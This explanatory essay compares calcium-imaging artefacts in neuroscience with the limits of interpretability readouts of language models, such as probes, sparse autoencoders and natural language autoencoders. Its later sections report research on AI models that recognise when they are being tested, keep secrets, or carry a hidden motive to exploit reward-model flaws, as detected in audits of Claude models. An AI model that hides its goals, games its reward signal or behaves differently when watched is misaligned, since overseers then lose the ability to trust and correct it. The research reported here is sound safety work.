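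An overlap of 0.1 is not unusual. Two random directions in a space of n dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.02 for the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Small overlaps add up when many features are active. If k other features each have a strength of 1, their combined effect on the score is typically about √(k/n), or 0.26 for 160 active features in Gemma-2-2B. That could hide a target of strength 0.2 but not one of strength 1. Real features are not arranged at random, and features for related concepts probably overlap more than random directions do.

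A researcher who knows the interfering feature's direction can correct for it. If the target feature's direction is (1, 0) and the other's is about (0.1, 0.995), a readout of (1, −0.1) gives 1 for the target and almost exactly 0 for the other. A probe can learn this correction from labelled examples, but only if the interfering feature varies independently of the label in the training data. For example, if the training data for a probe for financial "banks" contained no texts about flooding, the probe could not have learned to correct for a flood feature that overlaps its direction.

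The correction also can't be complete when there are more features than dimensions, because no set of linear readouts can then measure every feature without interference from the others. An SAE is designed to get around this limit by using sparsity. If only 20 features out of thousands are active, it may be possible to work out which 20.

Korznikov and colleagues tested how well sparse autoencoders (SAEs) recover known features from artificial activations. They placed 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the right number of features and the right sparsity. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features, and one of them found only 3. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four designs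 explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones. An SAE can rebuild a mixture fairly well without separating its sources.

In tissue, contamination affects the recording but not the brain, because neurons do not receive their input through the microscope. In a network, a later layer that reads along the target's direction would get the same false score of 1 as the researcher's probe. The overlap could then cause errors in the model's own computation as well, though finding out whether the layer uses that direction requires an intervention.

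### How mixed are individual neurons?

Researchers might avoid this problem if they could read a network one neuron at a time. A neuron here is a single unit inside an MLP. It multiplies a fixed vector by its activation, which is a single number, and adds the result to the residual stream.

The standard view has been that neurons are too mixed to interpret individually. Anthropic (2023) called the neuron the network's most natural computational unit but found it an unnatural unit for human understanding. This view rests on two claims, which Chan (2024) distinguishes in *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*. Polysemanticity is the observation that many neurons fire for several unrelated concepts, and superposition is one proposed explanation for it. The observation could be right even if the explanation is wrong.

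Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged both in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), which counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models.

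The argument against superposition comes mainly from image models. If networks combine unrelated concepts in one neuron when they run out of neurons, smaller networks should have more arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata trained image models across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader concepts instead. For example, a smaller model had one neuron for all cars, while a larger model had several for different kinds. Many of the remaining mixtures could be understood from how the neuron developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

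The 90% figure depends heavily on definitions. Cammarata calls the essay an informal working hypothesis and says the number changes with the cut-off for weak activations and with what counts as "one thing". For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which a reader could count as one thing or several.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which Anthropic published in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, one neuron adds the word "John" in response to two kinds of prompt that look unrelated, those about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and those about the author of the fourth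 Gospel.

This result bears more on what neurons do than on how to read them. An observer who had seen the neuron fire only on biblical texts might wrongly take its activation on a prompt about password cracking as a sign of religion. The words "at once" also matter, because a neuron that contributed one concept in some texts and an unrelated one in others would pass the test. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested selected neurons as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

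Other researchers have asked how many neurons matter at a time. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons provide as sparse a set of features as an SAE does. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a Goodfire study that Cammarata co-wrote, switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They concede that some neurons are polysemantic, but they find that the strongest activations have the most influence on the model and are the easiest to describe, so a strong activation is probably safer to interpret than a weak one.

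In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a group that posts as inneratom-ai applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This increase makes a complete account of a large model's activity harder to write, even if each neuron is easy to describe. The group didn't test how many jobs each neuron has, and it says it plans to test the 90% claim next.

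Together, these studies are good evidence that neurons in current models are much less mixed than researchers believed in 2023. But overlap is still a problem for probes and SAEs that read the residual stream. If 286,000 neurons each add a fixed vector to a stream of several thousand dimensions, many of those vectors must overlap, even if each neuron has a clear function.

### Can a probe supply its own answer?

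A readout can also produce a convincing result that depends little on what the network learned. This happens when verbalisers invent details, and it happens in other ways with probes and SAEs.

A flexible probe may do well by memorising. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to label each word's part of speech from the network's activation for that word. "Cat" is almost always a noun, so a probe that recognises "cat" and has memorised its label will usually be right, even if the network does not represent nouns as a category.

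In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect when a probe succeeds by memorising. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same one wherever the word appeared. "Cat" might always be 7 and "run" always 3. Grammatical knowledge couldn't help with these labels, so a probe could succeed only by recognising words and memorising their labels. They then subtracted the probe's accuracy on the control task from its accuracy on the real one and called the difference "selectivity", a term neuroscientists use differently.

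For example, a linear probe might score 95% on real labels and 60% on random ones, a difference of 35 points. A more flexible probe might score 96% and 90%, a difference of 6. The flexible probe is more accurate, but its result is weaker evidence that the activations are organised by part of speech. Even a large difference does not show whether training produced that organisation or whether the model uses it.

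### Interpretable features in random networks

To find out what training contributed, researchers can apply the same readout to an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using SAEs on open Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the ordinary models, on versions with all weights randomised, and on versions with all weights randomised except the trained token vectors. As a control, they also gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent vector.

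To score the features, a language model first wrote an explanation of each one from the texts that activated it. It then used the explanation to judge whether tokens in a passage were marked correctly. In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The gap between trained and randomised networks was wider in smaller models.

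The features of the trained and randomised models differed in a way that the average score did not show. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread increased in later layers, which fits the idea that later features are more abstract. In the randomised models it stayed low, because many features responded to only one token or a few. An explanation of such a feature, for example "the word 'Tuesday'", is easy to write and check, so it scores well even though it describes nothing the network learned.

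Korznikov and colleagues reversed the test by randomising parts of the SAE and leaving the language model intact. One version fixed the SAE's directions at random values, another fixed the patterns that switch each feature on, and a third let the directions move only slightly from a random start. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.69 against 0.72 on a test of whether single features match known concepts. On a test of editing the model's behaviour, the restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

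The version with slightly movable directions is a less severe test than it seems. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but that still allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with a feature at right angles to the start, so such an SAE can learn a good deal. Even so, its scores are evidence against treating a high score as proof that an SAE found the model's own features.

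### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues gave neuroscientists a famous warning of this kind when they put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found spots in its brain whose signal seemed to track the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis did not correct for multiple comparisons. If a program tests 50,000 spots and each has a 0.1% chance of a false positive, about 50 will look significant even when there is no real effect.

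*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025), accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies the lesson to AI. The researchers set all the weights of BERT, an older language model, at random, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several of the main patterns of variation in these averages correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not been trained on.

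They propose comparing every finding with the same analysis of randomised networks. The researcher chooses a measure of success, such as probe accuracy, computes it for the trained network, and repeats the whole procedure on B random ones. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If two of 20 random networks match or beat the trained one, p is 3/21, or 0.14. If none do, p is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The number of random networks therefore limits how strong the evidence can be. A researcher who tests 12 layers and divides the threshold by 12 to correct for the 12 comparisons would need at least 239 random networks.

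Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three probing tasks, with 20 random networks for each:

| Property | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, in BERT | Every layer did better, by a wide margin | No layer was significantly better |
| Part of speech, in BERT | Accuracy peaked in the middle layers | Only the middle layers were significantly better, by smaller margins |
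| Location of named places, in Pythia-160M | The token vectors alone already did better | The final layers were significantly better |

For the place names, the team randomised the layers but kept the trained token vectors, so the comparison isolates what the layers added.

The sentiment result shows that a probe doing better than guessing on this task is poor evidence that the network learned to represent sentiment. BERT may still represent sentiment, since the trained network's advantage grew in later layers and a test with 20 random networks might miss a modest difference.

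Méloux and colleagues regard the test as a low bar. They think the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same activations equally well, as when two SAEs divide a plane along different axes. Beating a random network does not show which explanation is right. They therefore want researchers to report how uncertain an explanation is, and to test it against serious rival explanations of the computation as well as random networks.

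### When a random network gives a real signal

The comparison with the salmon is misleading in one respect. The fish's brain contained no information about the photographs, whereas a random BERT still receives the words of the review, and reviews that contain "terrible" tend to be negative. Random weights scramble the vector for "terrible" the same way each time, so a probe can learn to recognise the result. The probe's success on new sentences suggests that it found real information that came from the text rather than from training.

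Heap and colleagues show why the same can happen with SAEs. Leaving out noise, suppose that the input is x = Dz, where z is a list of mostly inactive features and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

Only the directions of the features have changed, from D to WD, while their strengths in z are the same. An SAE may be able to find the new directions. The nonlinear steps of a real network complicate this, but much of the structure seemed to survive them in small simulations.

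In those simulations, the outputs of small random networks also looked fairly sparse when the inputs were plain noise, so some apparent structure may come from the network's design rather than from the data or training. Heap and colleagues leave open whether the data or the design matters more in full-sized models. Their control suggests that the features people can name come from the data, since explanations scored near chance once tokens lost their consistent identity.

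A positive result in a random network is therefore an error only relative to a particular claim, and different comparisons test different claims:

| What the researcher randomises | What a clearly better score on the real case supports |
|---|---|
| The labels of the examples | The activations carry information about the property |
| The label of each word, as in a control task | The probe did more than memorise words |
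| All of the network's weights | Training made the property easier to read |
| The layers, but not the token vectors | The layers added something to the token vectors |
| The SAE's directions | Training the SAE found structure that random directions miss |

A company that wants to flag harmful requests may need only the first row. If a probe catches them reliably, it matters little that a probe on a random network would also catch many of them, although a cheaper text filter might then work as well. A researcher who claims that a model has learned to recognise deception needs the later rows, because the probe may only be detecting differences in wording between deceptive and honest texts.

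## Whether measuring changes the system

The errors described so far affect only the measurement. An indicator can also change the neuron itself, and when it does, even a perfect recording may show activity that would not have happened without it.

### How an indicator affects a cell

Neurons use calcium to release chemical signals, regulate ion channels and control genes. In *Physiology of intracellular calcium buffering*, Eisner, Neher and colleagues (2023) estimate that only about 1% of the calcium in most resting cells is free. The rest is bound to proteins and smaller molecules known as buffers. An indicator must bind calcium to detect it, so it also acts as a buffer.

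For a small influx of calcium, the effect is roughly

Δfree = Δtotal / (1 + κ_cell + κ_indicator)

Here Δtotal is the calcium that enters, Δfree is the rise in free calcium, and each κ is the number of ions a buffer binds for every ion that stays free. If the cell's own buffers have a κ of 99, one ion in 100 stays free. Adding an indicator with a κ of 100 reduces this to one in 200, which halves the rise. The calcium also takes about twice as long to clear, because the cell can pump out only free ions.

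For an indicator with one binding site,

κ_indicator = B·K / (K + c)²

where B is the total concentration of indicator, K is the calcium concentration that fills half of it, and c is the current level of free calcium. If K is 375 nM and c is 50 nM, 10 micromolar of indicator has a κ of about 21 and lowers the rise by 17%, while 50 micromolar has a κ of about 104 and halves it. GCaMP has four binding sites, so these numbers are only a guide, but they show why the amount of indicator matters.

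Experimenters can partly correct for buffering. In *Datasets for calcium dynamics comparison*, Hess, Pouzat and Kloppenburg describe measuring how much a known amount of added buffer slows the calcium signal's decay, then using that to estimate what the signal would be with only the cell's own buffers. This corrects the calcium estimate but can't show how the neuron would have fired without the added buffer.

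The calmodulin in GCaMP can also interfere with a cell. Neurons have their own calmodulin, which attaches to ion channels and other proteins and helps control them. Geng, Tang and colleagues (2022) found in *Chronic Ca2+ imaging of cortical neurons with long-term expression of GCaMP-X* that GCaMP also attaches to one of these channels, a calcium channel, and that the variant jGCaMP7b changes how the channel opens and closes.

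The team then imaged mouse neurons during whisker stimulation. In some cells, GCaMP6m had built up in the nucleus. Four to six weeks after injection, when researchers usually consider imaging safe, these cells already responded less than cells with a redesigned indicator, GCaMP-X. GCaMP-X has an added segment that keeps its calmodulin from attaching to the cell's proteins, and a tag that keeps it out of the nucleus. None of the GCaMP-X cells had a filled nucleus after 13 weeks, although the team had injected the virus at ten times the concentration. GCaMP-X still binds calcium, so buffering is probably not the only cause of the damage.

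### Seizure-like events in GCaMP6 mice

In *Aberrant Cortical Activity in Multiple GCaMP6-Expressing Transgenic Mouse Lines* (2017), Steinmetz, Buetfering and colleagues reported large, brief events in the cortex of some mice bred to carry GCaMP6. These resembled the bursts of activity that occur between seizures in people with epilepsy. The most affected mice had three added genes: Ai93, which contains GCaMP6f; Emx1-Cre, which directs it to excitatory neurons; and Camk2a-tTA, which Ai93 also needs in order to be active.

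The researchers first noticed the events with electrodes that record the combined electrical activity of many cells. The events were larger than 1 millivolt and occurred about once every 2 to 10 seconds. When the team plotted the height of every peak in a recording against its width, the events formed a separate cluster of tall, narrow peaks. All four mice with the three genes had this cluster, while ten mice from five other lines, including ordinary laboratory mice, did not.

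The same plot revealed the events in widefield imaging, in which a camera films a large area of cortex at once. Across four laboratories and 17 genotypes, 63 of 175 mice had them. They appeared in 30 of the 32 mice with Emx1-Cre, Ai93 and a tTA gene that were imaged with a view of a whole hemisphere. None of the 53 mice from eight other genotypes had them.

An experimenter could easily miss these events. They were strongest towards the front and side of the cortex and often did not reach the visual cortex, where many laboratories image. At the Allen Institute, 5 of 7 mice with the three genes showed events when the whole hemisphere was visible, compared with 4 of 11 imaged through a smaller window. Two-photon imaging can miss the events because many individual neurons may take little part in them. In one mouse, the team could see them by averaging the brightness of the entire image.

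Affected mice learned and performed tasks about as well as others, and their visual responses looked similar to those of ordinary mice once the researchers excluded periods with events. But 13 of 91 mice with susceptible genotypes had full seizures, compared with none of 92 others. The true number may be higher, since nobody watched the mice all the time.

Two comparisons point to GCaMP as a major cause. In mice with the gene Rbp4-Cre, GCaMP normally appears mainly in one layer of the cortex. In four of these mice, an accidental genetic change in an earlier generation had removed this restriction, so GCaMP spread widely. All four had events, compared with none of the 11 mice in which the restriction was intact, although both groups had the same added genes. Steinmetz and colleagues also gave some mice doxycycline, a drug that blocked GCaMP production until the mice were seven weeks old. Three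 of five untreated mice developed events, while none of the 13 treated mice did, though two of the treated mice had seizures. Cre and tTA can also be toxic, and the team could not rule out a contribution from them.

### Seizures from the dentate gyrus

Using a virus to deliver GCaMP to adult mice avoids exposing the developing brain to it, but this can cause seizures too. In *Expression of GCaMP6s in the dentate gyrus induces tonic–clonic seizures*, Teng, Wang and colleagues (2024) injected the virus into the dentate gyrus on one side of the brain. The dentate gyrus is a part of the hippocampus that filters incoming signals and has a known role in epilepsy. They recorded electrical activity from the surface of the brain over 12 weeks, with four mice in each group.

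| What the virus carried | Seizures recorded |
|---|---|
| GCaMP6s | Repeated, mostly in weeks 6 to 8 |
| GCaMP6s, diluted 50-fold | One |
| GCaMP6s, with a different virus type and promoter | One |
| GCaMP6f | One, in week 2 |
| Green fluorescent protein alone | None |
| jGCaMP7s, with a different promoter | 11, all in one mouse |
| jGCaMP8s | An average of 114 per mouse |

(A promoter is the stretch of DNA that controls where and how strongly a gene is active.)

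Mice that received green fluorescent protein, which glows but doesn't sense calcium, had no seizures, so the injection, the virus and a foreign protein are unlikely to be enough to cause them. The results with diluted virus suggest that the amount of GCaMP6s matters. The worst indicator was jGCaMP8s, one of the two that can reliably reveal single spikes in the cortex, so choosing an indicator for its sensitivity alone may be risky.

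Teng and colleagues restricted GCaMP6s to one cell type at a time to find which cells were responsible for the seizures. Seizures occurred when GCaMP6s was in granule cells, the main excitatory cells of the dentate gyrus, but not when it was in mossy cells or inhibitory cells. In brain slices taken seven weeks after injection, granule cells with GCaMP6s fired more spikes in response to the same electrical current than those with green fluorescent protein. By week 10, when seizures in the living mice had mostly stopped, the difference was much smaller.

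The groups were small, and the researchers did not assign mice at random or conceal which group each mouse was in. Even so, biased scoring can't easily explain the difference between no seizures and more than a hundred per mouse.

Milder disturbances could be mistaken for a scientific finding. In *Aberrant hippocampal Ca2+ microwaves following synapsin-dependent adeno-associated viral expression of Ca2+ indicators*, Masala, Mittag and colleagues (2024) describe waves of calcium, 200 to 300 micrometres across, that moved slowly through the hippocampus about four weeks after a standard injection. They first saw the waves in mice with a genetic form of epilepsy, which could easily have been blamed for them, but then found them in all four ordinary mice given the same procedure. Halving the dose of a related indicator reduced the share of affected mice from four in five to three in seven. The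 waves did not appear in the neocortex, in three lines of mice bred to carry GCaMP, or in five mice in which only a sparse set of excitatory cells carried it.

### Preparations with little change

Many GCaMP preparations show no such disturbance. Siegle and colleagues used electrodes to compare GCaMP6f mice with ordinary ones and found similar firing rates and selectivity, with slightly more bursting in some mouse lines. The indicator's effect on the cells therefore cannot explain the large gap in selectivity between their imaging and electrode data.

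Even mice with the combination of genes that Steinmetz and colleagues flagged can give normal results. Kim, Chaloner and colleagues (2020), in *Opposing Somatic and Dendritic Expression of Stimulus-Selective Response Plasticity*, used mice with these genes and gave them doxycycline until weaning. Electrode recordings from the visual cortex showed that the mice's contrast sensitivity, visual acuity and changes in response to a familiar pattern were comparable to those of littermates without GCaMP. The tests used only five to seven mice per group and covered a region that the seizure-like events often do not reach, so they are better evidence about vision than about the rest of the brain.

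*Quantitative comparison of novel GCaMP-type genetically encoded Ca2+ indicators in mammalian neurons* reports that, in brain slices, GCaMP3 had no significant effect on the electrical properties of cortical cells, though two of the five other indicators tested seemed to make spikes broader and harder to trigger.

The risk therefore depends on the indicator, the dose, the brain region and how long the cells have been making the indicator. The absence of seizures does not rule out a problem. Huang and colleagues excluded mice with seizures from their paired recordings, yet spiking patterns commonly differed between the GCaMP6s and GCaMP6f lines. Steinmetz and colleagues recommend confirming results with other techniques and in ordinary mice where possible.

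### Copying activations

Plain recording of a language model has no such effect. The program copies the activation and passes the original to the next layer, so the model produces the same output as it would without recording. A researcher can check this by running the same input with and without the recording code. A neuroscientist cannot replay a trial, so they have to compare different cells or animals.

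Running a readout on the copy is equally harmless, so the model changes only if something derived from the readout goes back into it.

### Putting a reconstruction in place of the activations

One way to test an SAE is to let the model run on its output. The researcher replaces the activation h at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction ĥ, leaves the later layers as they are, and measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. The later layers then work from an altered signal, much as a neuron works with calcium levels that its indicator has altered. (This comparison is an inference, and the papers on SAEs do not make it.)

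The usual measure is cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p over many tokens, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Delisle and Tan call the increase in loss the splice cost:

splice cost = loss with ĥ − loss with h

Many papers instead report the share of the loss recovered. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines it as

recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with ĥ) / (loss with zeros − loss with h)

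where "loss with zeros" is the loss after setting the whole activation to zero. A value of 1 means that the model predicts as well as before, and 0 means that the reconstruction is no better than zeros.

This second measure can make an SAE look better than it is, because zeroing a layer can greatly increase the loss. Suppose the loss is 3.0 normally, 3.2 with the reconstruction and 10.0 with the layer zeroed. The SAE recovers 6.8/7.0, or 97%. But the increase of 0.2 means the typical probability of the correct token (its geometric mean) has fallen by 18%.

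Splicing a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction into a model makes the model perform worse. Delisle and Tan reduced this effect by up to 44% in models whose activations vary mostly along one direction. They removed that direction from the activations before training the autoencoder, then added it back to the reconstruction.

Changes can also cancel out in an average. If the loss rises by 0.3 on one text and falls by 0.3 on another, the average change is zero, even though the model's predictions changed on both. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, avoid this by taking the absolute difference for each text before averaging. In Llama-3-8B, they found that substitution disrupted the model less at later layers than at early and middle ones. The SAEs reconstructed the later layers more accurately, and the rest of the model amplified the remaining errors less.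 In GPT-2 Small, the choice of layer made much less difference.

Replacing a layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction can even reduce the loss. *DLM-Scope* (2026) found this in some shallow layers of diffusion language models, which produce text by gradually restoring a corrupted passage. Deeper layers were more sensitive when the SAE used too few features. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports a similar improvement in next-token prediction, with its SAE recovering 103% of the loss using 64 active features. The loss stayed below the original even when the method chose which layer to replace without using the correct next token.

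A lower loss is still a sign that the measurement has changed the model, though someone who wants better predictions may welcome it. A researcher who wants to explain the original model's behaviour should be as wary of a 0.2 decrease in loss as of a 0.2 increase.

Researchers can at least avoid substitution by saving the error, h − ĥ, and adding it back to the reconstruction, which restores the original activation exactly. They can then change one feature and know that any effect comes from that change rather than from reconstruction error. The saved error may still contain information that the SAE doesn't capture, so adding it back preserves the model's behaviour but doesn't make the SAE's description of it more complete.

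A readout can also affect a model without replacing any activations. If developers use its scores to train a model or to choose between models, the readout may stop tracking what it tracked before.

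## Readouts that describe activations in words

A verbaliser returns sentences, whereas a probe returns a number and an SAE returns a list of active features. Sentences are easy to read and can cover things nobody thought to build a probe for. But they also contain many more claims than a score does, and any of them can be wrong.

The most developed verbalisers are part of natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe the method and how they used it to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

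### From an activation to text and back

An NLA is a pair of language models, both adapted from the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in the place where its prompt would normally have a word, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only this description and tries to produce the original activation. Training adjusts both to reduce the average of

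‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation and ĥ is the reconstruction. An SAE trains in a similar way, but it has to squeeze the activation through a short list of features, while an NLA has to squeeze it through English.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to write descriptions that lead to a small error. Neither kind of training requires anyone to label what an activation means.

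This formula doesn't require the text to be readable, and in some early runs the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. To prevent this, the team has Claude Opus 4.5 read many snippets of text and list the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser and reconstructor first train on activations paired with these lists. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbaliser close to the style it has learned. The descriptions therefore begin as another model's guesses, made from the text without access to any activations.

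The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

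The two models could have reached these scores through a private code, for example by carrying information in the order of the sentences. The researchers tested this by shuffling the points in each description, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information lies in the ordinary meaning of the words rather than in how the verbaliser arranges them.

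### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a verbaliser that answers questions. Its developers train it on questions whose answers they know, as in the LatentQA method. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used about a million training examples of three kinds. The first kind were questions about instructions the model had received, such as the tone it was supposed to adopt. The second were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. In the third, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the place where the activations came from.

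The team then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one test, a model gives hints about a secret word but never states it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. The oracle had not been trained on activations from models with secrets, so what it learned carried over to a new kind of problem.

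Training on known answers is straightforward but limited to properties that researchers can label. An NLA doesn't have this limit, and it isn't given a question that might suggest an answer. An oracle asked whether a model took a user for a Russian speaker can make a reasonable guess from the question alone. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question could shift the scores by 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, invented an explanation about how memorable a brand name was.

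Oracles can also miss information that strongly affects the model's next step. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes a test in which an oracle read the tokens just before a model chose between answers A and B. It predicted the choice with an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than chance. The model may not have settled on an answer by then, but the result is a reason not to treat an oracle's guess, or its failure to mention something, as informative.

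### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Some early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian even at tokens before "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". In the five such transcripts they examined, each with a different language, the descriptions named the right language well before the switch and rarely named other foreign languages.

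Because the references appeared so early and with so little basis in the text, the team suspected that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the replies in the original language. They later found such data. This strongly supports the lead they got from the NLA, since the faulty data exist independently of any activation readout. It is weaker support for everything else in the descriptions, because the same data could have produced either a model that takes the user for a Russian speaker or one that is merely inclined to write Russian.

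The researchers also used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Safety results would be misleading if a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, and the model may not say that it suspects one. Generating hundreds of words about every activation takes a lot of compute, so the team sampled 50 random tokens from each transcript and had another model grade the descriptions of their activations. If any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test, the team counted the whole transcript as showing evaluation awareness.

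Anthropic's plain-language announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that the NLA found awareness in 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark. In a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, it found awareness 16% of the time, although the model never expressed any. In ordinary conversations on Claude's website, the figure was below 1%.

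To check these measurements, the team rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a casual message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though several of the changes were small enough to be noise. It also rose when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards a direction associated with testing, and fell when they pushed them away from it.

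Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use, but argue that it need not be a belief about being tested. A state that registers artificial wording or the format of a benchmark would respond to the same changes. One of the descriptions counted as showing test awareness contained only the claim that the text was "consistent with swebench task format", which supports their point. Recognising a familiar format is different from concluding that someone is running a test, though a model could easily go from one to the other.

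The percentages also depend on the counting rule. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware by mistake, because each has 50 chances to trigger the rule. The measure also misses some awareness. In a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model openly expressed it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare conditions, and the same caution applies to spike inference in the spinal cord.

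### Editing a description to change a rhyme

In another check, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model began the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break.

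This steering worked in about half of the attempts, with the model ending its line on "mouse" or "house". Some of the new lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". This is evidence that the edited part of the description corresponds to something that influences the rhyme. But the same description contained "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. A description can therefore be useful for steering even if parts of it are invented.

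Another weakness of the mouse edit is that it may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. To avoid this problem, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they told the model in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward, then asked for an odd number. The model usually gave an even one. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions and steered with the difference, the model gave more odd numbers, even though the edit contained no numbers. Šekrst and Geld point out that this edit would have the same effect whether the activation stored an instruction or a belief. Small changes to the prompt also altered the original behaviour, and that behaviour did not appear when the researchers used the public version of the model.

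A broader test measured whether NLAs help with a whole investigation. The team gave an AI auditor a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden motive was to exploit known flaws in the system that had scored its replies during training, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Auditors with an NLA identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, without access to the data that had instilled it. Auditors with other interpretability tools succeeded in less than 3% of attempts. The result depended heavily on the layer, because descriptions from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual quirks but not the motive behind them.

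### Which claims are true?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the invented parts of a description confabulations. To measure how common they are, the team ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the checkable claims and compare them with the text. The examples below come from a passage about the records of Korea's Joseon dynasty.

| Kind of claim | Example | Share that were true |
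|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text concerns Joseon historical records | 64% |
| Named entity | The text mentions a figure called Jungjong | 28% |
| Specific detail | The text contains a particular quotation | 24% |

If the errors were independent, a description with one claim about the theme and three about details would be entirely true less than 1% of the time at these rates. Most false claims were still related to the passage. For example, the NLA might name the wrong Korean source, but it rarely described an unrelated subject.

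Anthropic's researchers therefore read descriptions for their themes and put more trust in claims that recur at several nearby tokens, because such claims were true more often. Recurrence is only a partial safeguard, since the same verbaliser produces every description and can repeat a mistake across tokens.

The reconstruction error also gives some evidence about whether the claims in a description are true. Deleting a true claim increased the error more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to determine whether any individual claim was true.

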